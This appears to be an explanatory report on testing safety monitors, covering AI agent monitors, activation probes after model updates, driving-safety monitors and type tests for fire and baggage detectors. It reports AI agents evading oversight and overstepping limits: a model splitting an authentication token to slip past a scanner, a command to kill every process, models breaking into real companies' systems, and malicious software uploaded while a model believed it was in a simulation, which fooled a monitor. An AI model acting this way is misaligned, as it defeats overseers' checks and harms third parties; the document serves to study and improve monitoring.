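With agents, it is even harder to guess what would have happened next. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in. A log recorded without the monitor can't show whether Claude would have found a safer way. Even if the log contains three dangerous actions in a row, a person might not have had to step in, because Claude might not have tried the second action after the first was refused.

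If the model in a recording had been blocked, it might have tried something worse. In one of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked a long-running model because it detected an authentication token, a kind of password for software. The model then split the token into two fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. A recording made without the scanner would contain only the first, undisguised attempt, which is easier to catch.

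At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 independent actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm ended the session, auto mode would be nearly useless for long tasks. According to Anthropic, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, because Claude finds another route. Replaying recordings gives the 0.4% rate, but only a closed-loop test or real use can measure how much each false alarm disrupts the task.

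Developers can run the agent again so that it can respond to the monitor. OpenAI used the word "replayed" for a test of this kind. It rebuilt a small set of environments in which the long-running model had misbehaved and let the model work in them with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity, but it published no counts. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

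The model generates new actions in such a test, so it may not repeat the behaviour the developers want the monitor to catch. OpenAI acknowledges this and attributes it to randomness and imperfections in the rebuilt environments.

In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined hacking exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. In one exercise, a research model broke into a real company's systems and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point in the transcript, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original recording shows an unusually good outcome, so a developer who replayed it to a monitor would see none of the attacks that usually followed.

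### Cases that nobody labelled

Measuring a miss rate requires labels, but usually people have labelled only the recordings that an earlier monitor flagged.

Suppose the recordings contain 100 true cases. The older monitor flagged 60 of them, and only those have labels. The new monitor catches 57 of the 60 and 10 of the other 40.

| | True cases | Older monitor caught | New monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
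| Flagged earlier and labelled | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Never flagged, no label | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 67 |

The new monitor appears to detect 57 of 60 cases, or 95%, but its true detection rate is 67%. The older monitor appears to detect every case because the labels are its own alarms. The new monitor therefore looks slightly worse, although it detects seven more cases. If the developer treats unlabelled recordings as harmless, the ten cases that only the new monitor detects count as false alarms.

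We can do the same calculation with real data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that testers rejected, so it blocked 137 of those 143 (96%) and 88% of the rest.

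Using people's rejections as labels would thus have overstated the detection rate as 96%, when it was actually 89%. The difference is small because the commands were blatant and auto mode did well on both groups. It could be larger for subtle actions, which are harder for both people and monitors.

The 52 real dangerous actions have the same weakness, because they came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. If employees notice dangerous commands about as rarely as the paid testers did, most such actions were never collected.

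The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged recordings too. This works well when dangerous cases are common, but it takes much more labeling when they are rare. If the 100 cases in the example were spread over a million recordings, about one unflagged recording in 25,000 would contain a dangerous case. The developer would have to label about 75,000 recordings to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Finding ten would take about 250,000, which is two years of work for one person at a minute per recording.

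A smaller sample gives an erratic estimate. If she labels 1% of the unflagged recordings, there is a 67% chance that she finds no true cases, in which case her estimate of the detection rate stays at 95%. If she finds one that the new monitor missed, it counts as 100 such cases in the whole collection, and her estimate drops to 57/160, or 36%.

It is cheaper to label only the recordings on which the monitors disagree. In the example, this would find the ten extra cases but none of the 30 that both monitors missed, and the apparent detection rate would be 67/70, still 96%. The developer could try to estimate the hidden cases from the overlap, as ecologists do when they catch animals twice to count a population. If the two monitors made independent mistakes, the total number of cases would be about

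60 × 67/57 ≈ 71.

The true number is 100. The estimate is too low because both monitors tend to catch the same easy cases. She can also sample more heavily from recordings that scored just below the threshold, and weight each case she finds to correct for the uneven sampling. This saves a lot of labelling if the missed cases have fairly high scores, but very little if both monitors give them the same scores as ordinary recordings.

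### Searching millions of transcripts

The hacking exercises show how rare the true cases can be. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 past runs, which found that in six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had noticed at the time. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six.

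Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts, but it missed a batch from runs that had also had internet access. Staff came across this batch, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding them again is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how many incidents of another kind the search would miss.

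Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyber classifiers it ships with one of its models would have blocked all three, and auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning, missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

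That failure is the most informative result of the test because it reveals a specific weakness that Anthropic can work on. The successes prove much less, since a monitor that catches three out of three independent incidents could still have a true miss rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. CyberScoop quotes an OpenAI report describing a similar check on recordings from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

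Developers with few real cases can insert synthetic ones, which need no labelling, into real recordings. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research placed synthetic attacks in real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had got past auto mode's monitor. Anthropic improved the monitor, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the monitor's weaknesses and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

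Incomplete labels can also distort a comparison between two modes of use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade them for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The shares could differ by about this much even if both modes were equally dangerous. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, 60 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems caught all 60. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode, so it's unclear whether something like this happened.

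### Inputs that a replay doesn't reproduce

A recording may lack information that the monitor would have in service. Compressed video loses fine noise, which could matter to a monitor that checks image statistics. After the Apollo pilot, Anthropic gave auto mode information about whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. If older logs lack those facts, a replay can't test how well the monitor uses them.

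A less obvious problem for probes is that the activations they read depend on how the server does its arithmetic. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because the processor rounds as it goes, a different order can produce a slightly different sum. Rounding also depends on the number format. The 32-bit format fp32 is more precise than the two common 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16, and bf16 rounds about eight times as coarsely as fp16.

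In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often such differences change a probe's verdict. The September study used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. The probes read either the end of the prompt or a token the model had generated. Khatri ran the models with batches of 4, 8 and 16 and in the three formats, then compared each probe's verdicts on the same examples between pairs of runs.

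| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Where both runs wrote the same tokens | Where the tokens differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the end of the prompt, when both runs had read identical text, fewer than one verdict in a thousand changed. During generation, verdicts changed almost only in examples where the two runs had written different tokens. These made up about a fifth of the examples and accounted for about 96% of the changes at the 20th token.

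The text differs because a language model often has two nearly equal candidates for the next token. A tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and it then continues from a different word. Changing only the batch size in bf16 altered the first generated token in 2.1% of examples, and by the 20th token the two runs differed in 25%. In fp32, changing the batch size altered no tokens or verdicts.

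For a replay, developers should store the tokens the model wrote and feed those back in. If they store only the prompt and have the model answer again, the probe may score a different answer. Khatri recommends either recomputing the activations from the stored text in a fixed way or using server software whose results don't depend on the batch.

At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average. A replay can therefore give nearly the right error rates even when many individual verdicts differ. That is good enough for choosing between two monitors, but a replay is less reliable for determining whether a probe would have flagged one particular conversation.

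Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these because they run at low false-alarm rates on harder cases, where more scores lie close to the threshold. Commercial servers also use batches larger than 16. A developer who already has a probe in service can measure the effect directly by saving its live scores with the recordings and comparing them with the replay scores.

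## Why a test result may not survive a change in the monitored system

Developers often update driving software and language models, sometimes every few weeks. After each update, a monitor's existing recordings and test results come from an older version of the system it watches, and repeating every test is expensive.

For a car, there is a tempting way to avoid most of this work. Hazard coverage is the share of dangerous situations that the monitor detects and averts. If the driving software creates h hazards over some distance and the monitor's coverage is c, then

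accidents = h × (1 − c).

Suppose the software creates one hazard every 10,000 km and coverage, c, is 99%, so there is one accident every million kilometres. Test cars would have to drive about ten million kilometres to have ten accidents, but they would meet 100 hazards in the first million. The developers could measure coverage once, by staging thousands of hazards in a simulator. After an update, they would measure only the new hazard rate and multiply it by 1 − c, using the old value of c.

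A test result still applies after the driving software changes only if the monitor's coverage stays the same, and there's no reason to expect that. In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010), Popov and Strigini examined the general case, where one component does the work and a second checks it. They found that predicting the checker's benefit involves the same difficulties as predicting the benefit of running several versions of a program side by side.

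### Coverage as a weighted average

A monitor handles some kinds of hazard better than others. If the driving software creates h₁ hazards of the first kind, h₂ of the second and so on, and the monitor averts shares c₁, c₂ and so on of them, its overall coverage is

c = (h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + …) / (h₁ + h₂ + …).

The driving software determines the weights in this average. Imagine a monitor that averts 99% of hazards of kind A, such as a slow car ahead, and 20% of hazards of kind B, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Two versions of the software drive the same distance:

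| | Hazards A | Hazards B | Accidents A | Accidents B | All accidents | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 8 | 8.9 | 91.1% |
| Version 2 | 15 | 15 | 0.15 | 12 | 12.15 | 59.5% |

Version 2 drives better, creating 30 hazards instead of 100. But the vehicle has 37% more accidents, because the monitor would have averted most of the hazards that disappeared. A developer who assumed that coverage was still 91.1% would predict 2.67 accidents, less than a quarter of the true number.

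Coverage can fall even when the car becomes safer. If version 2 created 15 hazards of kind A and only 10 of kind B, coverage would fall to 67.4%, but accidents would also fall, to 8.15. As long as the monitor's coverage of each kind stays the same, accidents can rise only if some kind of hazard becomes more common. That could happen if the software learns to follow other cars at a safer distance but also to pass parked vans faster.

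### Five stages of one driver

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a neural network to drive by trial and error and saved it at five successive stages. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was a conventional program that used lidar to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked if the car was about to come too close. The weighted average applies to it as it does to a learned monitor.

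Each of the five networks drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, and the researchers recorded the starting conditions and every action. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, logging its alarms but keeping the brake disabled until two seconds before the recorded crash. They judged two seconds long enough to react and stop from the car's top speed of 50 km/h. They counted an intervention as successful if the car avoided the crash.

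The delay keeps the two runs comparable. If an early false alarm had slowed the car, the car might never have met the hazard that caused the crash, and the monitor would have seemed to prevent an accident that the car avoided by luck.

In the lightest traffic, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
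| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Without the monitor, the stage 5 network crashed 42% less often than the stage 2 network, but with the monitor it crashed slightly more often. In the three busier kinds of traffic, it crashed 26% to 33% less often without the monitor and 14% to 18% more often with it. A developer who assumed that the coverage measured at stage 2 still held would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for stage 5, averaged over all traffic levels, but the actual rate was 0.174.

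Coverage can fall even when the driver gets worse. The stage 3 network drove worse than the stage 2 network, and the monitor averted a smaller share of its crashes. In the two kinds of traffic with extra vehicles, the false alarm rate doubled from 0.4% of simulation steps at stage 1 to 0.8% at stage 5.

Each run ended at its first crash, so each coverage figure is based on at most 600 crashes. That is enough to show that the fall from 76% to 57% is real. The rise from 0.120 to 0.125 crashes per kilometre could easily be due to chance, but the average increase of 13% across all four traffic levels is harder to dismiss as chance.

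Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. The car was primitive, and even the best network crashed about once every 3.4 km without the monitor. All five networks came from a single training process. The test left out accidents caused by false alarms, such as a rear-end collision after sudden braking, so the monitor could only help in the results. A network that learns bold manoeuvres it would complete safely might trigger more emergency braking, and counting accidents caused by false alarms could then make the later stages look worse.

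### Probes on an updated model

An update to the monitored system affects a probe more directly than it affects the lidar brake. The brake measures the road with its own sensor, while a probe reads the monitored model's activations, which change with the update even if the prompts stay the same.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the models. Some updates were quantizations, which store the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of additional weights.

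| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The losses also depended on the probe's target. Across all updates, 57% of the results for probes that detect personal information showed a loss of at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests and 8% for prompts the model should refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to rewrite text without personal information, which probably explains part of the 57% figure. The study has 2,520 results, but they come from two models and repeat the same tests at six layers with five versions of each probe, so the percentages aren't a forecast for other models.

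The information a probe needs usually survives fine-tuning. In 42 test cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70.

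Other probes have kept their accuracy through much larger changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, which had not yet been trained to chat. Tsatsos then tested each probe on two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on prompts from the same collection as the training data, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

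The main direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the size of the rotation was a poor guide to whether the probe still worked. A probe's score depends only on movement along its weight vector, so it can tolerate considerable change in other directions.

The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and Duan's most stable probes used the same collection. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also tested probes on XSTest, after fine-tuning models on only 256 or 512 examples. Shire and Kim (2026) report in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that the ordinary probes in the *Relative Representations* study lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of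 AUROC on average. Nobody has yet separated the effects of the model, the data and the amount of fine-tuning.

### The same ranking and a different false-alarm rate

The threshold may no longer work after a model update, even if the probe's AUROC stays about the same. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while replacing the model with its updated version. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

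In the most extreme case, they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its chat version. The false-alarm rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and detection rose from 40% to 79%, but the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. When they replaced an earlier chat version of Mistral-7B with a later one, false alarms fell by about 95% and detection fell from 74% to 37%. The AUROC again hardly changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

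Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but it changes how many scores exceed a fixed threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so that 1% of them exceed it. If an update to the monitored system raises all scores by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts set off an alarm.

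Real updates also change the spread of the scores. The changes in mean and spread together accounted for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons, while the change in mean alone did so in 46.

False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first group, nearly all of which replaced a base model with its chat version. In the second group, which mostly updated models already trained to chat, false alarms doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to what happens when a company updates a chatbot, but the two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

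Tsatsos's results show a similar problem. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the reasoning models, they flagged 38% to 68%, even though the AUROC had barely changed.

### Guard models and other outside monitors

Duan notes that a guard model is easier to reuse with another model because it reads text instead of activations. An unchanged guard model gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it, so its error rates on a stored collection of answers can't change when the chatbot does.

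A guard model's error rates in service can change when the chatbot it monitors is updated, because the updated chatbot writes different answers. If fine-tuning removes most of the blatantly harmful answers but leaves the subtle ones, the guard model will miss a larger share of what remains, just as the car's monitor averted a smaller share of version 2's hazards. The same is true of a monitor that reads an agent's actions. For example, the 17% miss rate of Claude Code's auto mode applies to the versions of Claude that employees were using at the time, and a new version may overstep in other ways.

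### Which tests to repeat

After the monitored model is updated, a probe's developer can first check the false-alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many score above the old threshold. This requires no new labels. In Shire and Kim's first group of tests, of 156 combinations of update and layer, this check detected 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and did not flag 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected only 2% of the large changes.

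If the false-alarm rate has changed, she can use the same prompts to set a new threshold. This brought the rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests of the first group. She needs to have kept the prompts, not just their scores, because the old scores are useless for the new model. The prompts must also resemble current traffic.

A new threshold doesn't restore detection. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after it, at the new threshold. The developer therefore has to test the miss rate separately, with labelled attacks of each kind. If the miss rate has become too high and she retrains the probe or realigns the activations, she has to measure both error rates again. Shire and Kim tried two ways of realigning activations, and one left the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests.

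A monitor that has its own sensor, or that reads only text, will raise the same alarms on old recordings after the system is updated, so the developer can't use them to measure the update's effect. She needs new runs in which the updated system makes its own mistakes. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that she has to test the system and the monitor together after every change to the learned component, which takes far more effort than testing each separately.

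Coverage figures for each kind of hazard make this somewhat easier. A developer could have used them to calculate version 2's 12.15 accidents from its new hazard counts. She could also have set an upper limit without knowing the mix of hazards, because if coverage is at least 20% for every kind, 30 hazards cause at most 24 accidents on average. But both calculations assume that the list of kinds is complete and that the hazards within each kind are equally hard to avert. If the new software drives faster, for example, the monitor may avert a smaller share of the hazards of the same kind.

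Improving the driver also leaves fewer hazards for measuring the monitor's coverage. If the monitor averts 18 of version 2's 30 hazards, the 95% confidence interval for its coverage runs from about 42% to 75%. The developer can stage more hazards in a simulator, but the measured coverage then depends on the mix of hazards she chooses.

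## Type testing

In most of the tests described so far, developers chose the conditions for their own monitors. Type tests are meant for buyers, such as an airport choosing a baggage scanner or a company choosing smoke detectors for a warehouse, who want results that don't depend on the maker's choices and that they can compare across products.

A type test is a fixed procedure in which a laboratory exposes a few specimens of a product to prescribed stimuli, such as a flame of a certain size, and compares their responses with a pass mark. If the specimens pass, the approval covers every unit of the same design, including units not yet built.

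Type testing only works if the specimens represent what the factory produces. Otherwise a maker could submit eight carefully adjusted detectors and sell worse ones. The design also has to stay the same after the test, and the test stimuli have to represent the conditions of use.

The specimens are less of a worry with a learned monitor, because every unit can run a copy of the same network. Testing eight units can reveal differences between their cameras, but it adds very little information about the network, which will make much the same mistakes in all eight. The design is a bigger worry, because the maker can replace the network in every unit overnight with a download. A network may also respond to a detail of a stimulus that the test's designers never considered, such as the edge of a screen.

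### Video detectors on a flame bench

EN 54-10, part of the EN 54 series of European standards for fire detection and alarm equipment, covers flame detectors, which traditionally sense the infrared or ultraviolet radiation from a fire. In its bench test, a methane burner produces a steady flame behind an aperture. An iris controls how much of the flame the detector can see, and a chopper interrupts the light at a regular rate to imitate flicker. The tester varies the distance between the flame and the detector and records the distance at which the detector responds. The flame and flicker are the same every time, so differences in the recorded distance come from the detectors.

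A video flame detector does the same job with a camera and image-analysis software. *The development of test methods to assess video flame and video smoke detectors* (Chagger, 2019) reports how two makers' systems performed on this bench at BRE, a British building research organisation. Neither system raised an alarm in the exact EN 54-10 set-up.

One system responded after the testers switched off the chopper and opened the iris fully, so it needed a steady flame. The other still didn't respond, because the flame had no real edges when viewed through the aperture. A Bunsen burner flame was too erratic to serve as a reference. When the testers filmed it for 20 seconds and looped the video, the system responded better, but its response still varied. They then cut out a 0.76-second segment in which the flame grew from its smallest size and shrank back, and repeated it to fill about 20 seconds.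 The system responded consistently to this clip on a laptop screen.

Eight cameras of this system responded at distances between 2,200 and 2,550 mm, with a mean of 2,337.5 mm. EN 54-10 limits two ratios:

- longest distance / mean distance = 2,550/2,337.5 ≈ 1.09 (limit 1.15)
- mean distance / shortest distance = 2,337.5/2,200 ≈ 1.06 (limit 1.22).

The system that needed a steady flame also met the limits, with ratios of 1.11 and 1.16 on its own version of the test.

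These ratios measure how consistent the units are with each other, and would be the same if every camera had responded at a tenth of the distance. The testers also chose the clip because the system responded to it, so the eight alarms are no evidence that the cameras would detect a fire in a warehouse, where the flame might be 30 metres away, half hidden by shelves and next to a sunlit window. Chagger accepts this, and describes the bench test as a controlled check that isn't intended to represent reality.

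Chagger calls the software "sophisticated analytical algorithms" and doesn't state whether any of it was learned, so the result isn't direct evidence about learned monitors. It does show that a stimulus designed for one way of sensing fire can be useless for testing a detector that senses it another way. Retraining a learned detector would raise the same problem each time, since the new version might no longer respond to the old clip.

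### Real fires and real smoke

EN 54-10 also includes full-scale fires. The laboratory burns heptane in one tray and methylated spirit in another, with eight detectors 12, 17 or 25 metres away, depending on their class. A screen hides the fire for the first minute. After the tester removes the screen, all eight detectors must raise an alarm within 30 seconds.

BRE burned the same fuels in the open on a 100-metre concrete strip, with one video flame detector from each of the two makers. It left out the screen because video systems need to view the scene before the fire starts. It lit 21 fires over two days but lost the data from one system. The other, set to a range of 35 metres, appeared able to detect fires repeatedly within 30 seconds. Its response times became longer and much more variable with distance, and gusts of up to 18 mph may have contributed.

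The bench test covered eight cameras but used no real fire. Real fires were lit in the outdoor test, which produced usable data from only one unit. Neither test can show whether cameras across a whole production run would detect a real fire.

The tests of video smoke detectors had a similar weakness. BRE filmed a smouldering wood fire whose smoke changed the picture at a nearly constant rate, then played the film in front of the cameras in a bench test. The systems responded inconsistently at first, partly because of the light level, the shadows of people moving about the room, and how long a system had viewed the scene before the smoke appeared. After BRE darkened the room and showed each camera the first frame for five minutes, both systems it tested met the consistency limits for ordinary smoke detectors.

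Those disturbances are normal in a warehouse. BRE had to remove them to make the test repeatable, but a buyer would want to know how well the detector works when they are present.

For the full-scale smoke tests, BRE lit 15 fires at night in a sealed hangar, with the cameras 35 metres from a painted screen and about 21 lux of light on it, which is challenging for most of these systems. Detectors from three makers raised an alarm 92%, 62% and 21% of the time. The colours of the smoke and the screen had a much smaller effect:

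| | White screen | Black screen |
|---|---|---|
| White smoke | 50% | 58% |
| Black smoke | 59% | 55% |

The sensitivity, lens and camera that each maker specified also affected the results, so the 21% may partly reflect poor settings. BRE reports no false-alarm rates for any of its tests, so a detector that raised an alarm at every cloud of steam or dust could have done very well in the hangar.

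Chagger argues that testing at many light levels and against many backgrounds would cost a lot for no significant benefit. The small differences in the table give this some support for colour but none for light levels, because all 15 fires used the same level. Chagger instead proposes combining a limited number of standard fires with a code of practice that requires further tests at each installation site. The site tests would use the building's own lighting and background, but the owner would have to repeat them after changing the background, for example by moving shelves.

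### Europe's tests of baggage detectors

Aviation security has type tests for detectors that are almost certainly learned. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, tests airport security equipment through its Common Evaluation Process, which it describes as a common reference for the national authorities that approve such equipment. ECAC doesn't approve equipment itself, but in the European Union a pass makes a product eligible for the "EU Stamp", which marks approved equipment.

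ECAC (2025) describes the procedure in its FAQ. Seven test centres, six in Europe and one in the United States, do the testing, nearly all of it in laboratories. The maker's staff train the testers to operate the machine but must stay away during the test. A small preliminary test shows whether a full one is worth the expense. If the machine does badly, the maker can withdraw it, try once to improve it, or continue anyway to collect data for later. The main test has enough trials to compare the machine statistically with the standard. The laboratory then explores other properties that may indicate how the machine would perform at an airport, but these don't count towards the pass.

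A pass applies to one configuration, the exact combination of detection hardware, detection software, auxiliary hardware and operating procedure. Auxiliary hardware includes the trays that hold passengers' bags. Because the tray appears in every X-ray image, a detector that learned from images of one tray may behave differently with another.

ECAC now has a category called automated prohibited items detection systems for baggage detectors of the kind described at the start. ECAC (2026) published the first result on 7 January, for software from SeeTrue, an Israeli company, running on scanners made by Analogic and Rapiscan. The entry lists two scanner models, version 41.11.0 of the detection algorithm, three trays by part number and a dated operating procedure. SeeTrue (2026) describes the software as AI-powered and calls the result a certification, a term ECAC reserves for decisions by national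 authorities.

On 10 April, ECAC (2026) added a system from Smiths Detection, a maker of scanners. It also relies on AI, according to Airport Industry-News' *Smiths Detection achieves certification for AI driven baggage screening solution*. By 28 July, when ECAC (2026) updated the list again, the Smiths entry had grown:

| | 10 April | 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 6040 CTiX | 6040 CTiX and 6040 CTiX Model S |
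| Detection algorithm | 20-72-11 | 20-72-11 and 20-78-41 |
| Trays | 3 part numbers | 6 part numbers |
| Operating procedure | 95596016 | 95596016 |

The dates 10 April, 20 May and 28 July appear beside the entry. The May date is marked CC, meaning that ECAC's management group accepted a change to the configuration as not affecting detection. The July date, like the original April one, has no letters. ECAC doesn't state which additions belong to which date, but its rules normally require a re-test for a new detection algorithm, so the second version probably came with the July date and at least some of the new hardware with the May date. There is a precedent for accepting the hardware without a re-test. In a letter to Smiths, ECAC (2022) extended earlier explosives-detection results to the lighter Model S after a test centre reviewed the company's evidence.

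A third code, CE, marks a clerical correction. SeeTrue's entry has one from February, when a tray's part number changed from 42112482 to 101019470.

The July entry for Smiths lists two scanners, two algorithms and six trays, or up to 24 combinations. An application for a full test or a re-test covers at most three configurations. An airport can't tell from the list whether every combination is valid or which ones a laboratory tested. If the laboratory tested the new algorithm only on the old scanner, and ECAC accepted the new scanner on evidence about the old algorithm, nobody may have tested the new algorithm on the new scanner. Accepting that pair would mean assuming that two changes that are harmless separately are also harmless together. That assumption wasn't always true of the image changes in SiMOOD.

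### What outsiders can find out

ECAC classifies its performance requirements as confidential. Makers can ask their national authority for access, and a restricted part of ECAC's website has summaries of the test methods, without the requirements. The public therefore doesn't know which prohibited items the laboratories use, how many they hide, what share the detector has to find or how many false alarms it may raise.

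Even the maker gets only part of its own result. The test centre gives it the provisional figures orally, with code names for the threats, and provides nothing in writing. ECAC publishes a list of the kinds of figure it discusses for seven older categories of equipment. For baggage scanners that look for explosives, these include the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in the laboratory. There is no such list yet for prohibited items detectors.

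Both listed systems meet Standard 1, but one could be far better than the other. An airport can't use the list to estimate how many bags its officers would have to search or what share of the alarms would be correct. It needs figures from the national authority or its own trial for that.

Outsiders also can't judge whether the test items resemble what passengers carry, and experts who know the items can get this wrong. The best-known case concerns explosives detection, a separate function. Passengers can leave liquids and laptops in their bags when the scanners meet a standard called C3. The European Commission had approved C3 scanners because ECAC's test reports showed that they met the standard. In July 2024 it restricted their use because of new technical information that ECAC states and laboratories had confirmed. ACI EUROPE, the airports' association, complained in *Changes to EU regulation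 restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* that there was no timetable for lifting the restriction, and called for steps to restore trust in the certification system.

A year later, some of the scanners were allowed to return to full use, based on the laboratories' reports on new tests. ECAC's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), a letter to Smiths, accepted three configurations for containers of up to two litres, under an exceptional procedure for "higher volumes". Airport Industry-News' *EU lifts 100ml restriction on carriage of liquids* reported that passengers at airports with the recertified scanner could then carry such containers again. The procedure's name and the two-litre limit suggest large containers had been part of the problem. If so, the scanners had probably passed a test that didn't represent the larger bottles people would bring once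 the rules allowed them.

### Measuring instruments that keep learning

A certificate for a fixed configuration doesn't fit a product that keeps learning after it is sold. Specialists in legal metrology, the law covering instruments such as gas meters and taximeters, have proposed a way to deal with this. Thiel (2025) explains how it would work in Europe in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology*.

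The proposal builds on an existing distinction between type-specific and device-specific parameters. Type-specific parameters are the same in every unit, and the maker can change them only through a certified update. Device-specific parameters, such as the adjustment that calibrates a particular scale against a reference weight, differ from unit to unit. They can change every day without a new approval, as long as the instrument records each change and its function stays the same.

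In 2023, the International Organization of Legal Metrology extended this to machine learning in its guide to software, D 31. The guide describes a "dynamic module", whose behaviour depends on device-specific parameters that may change during use. A "snapshot" records the module at one moment and can include a neural network's structure, its weights and the history of their changes. Under this scheme, a gas meter could keep adjusting its network's weights if the maker had planned for this and the assessors had evaluated the plan. Adding a layer would probably require a new certificate.

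The comparison between weights and ordinary adjustments is imperfect because an engineer can work out how a new scaling factor will affect every reading, but nobody can do this for a large change in a network's weights. After such a change, the readings might improve in summer and get worse in frost. A snapshot doesn't prevent that, but it lets an inspector establish which weights were in use when a disputed reading was made, and a laboratory could load them and repeat the type test. For that to help, someone has to decide how often to take a snapshot and when to test it.

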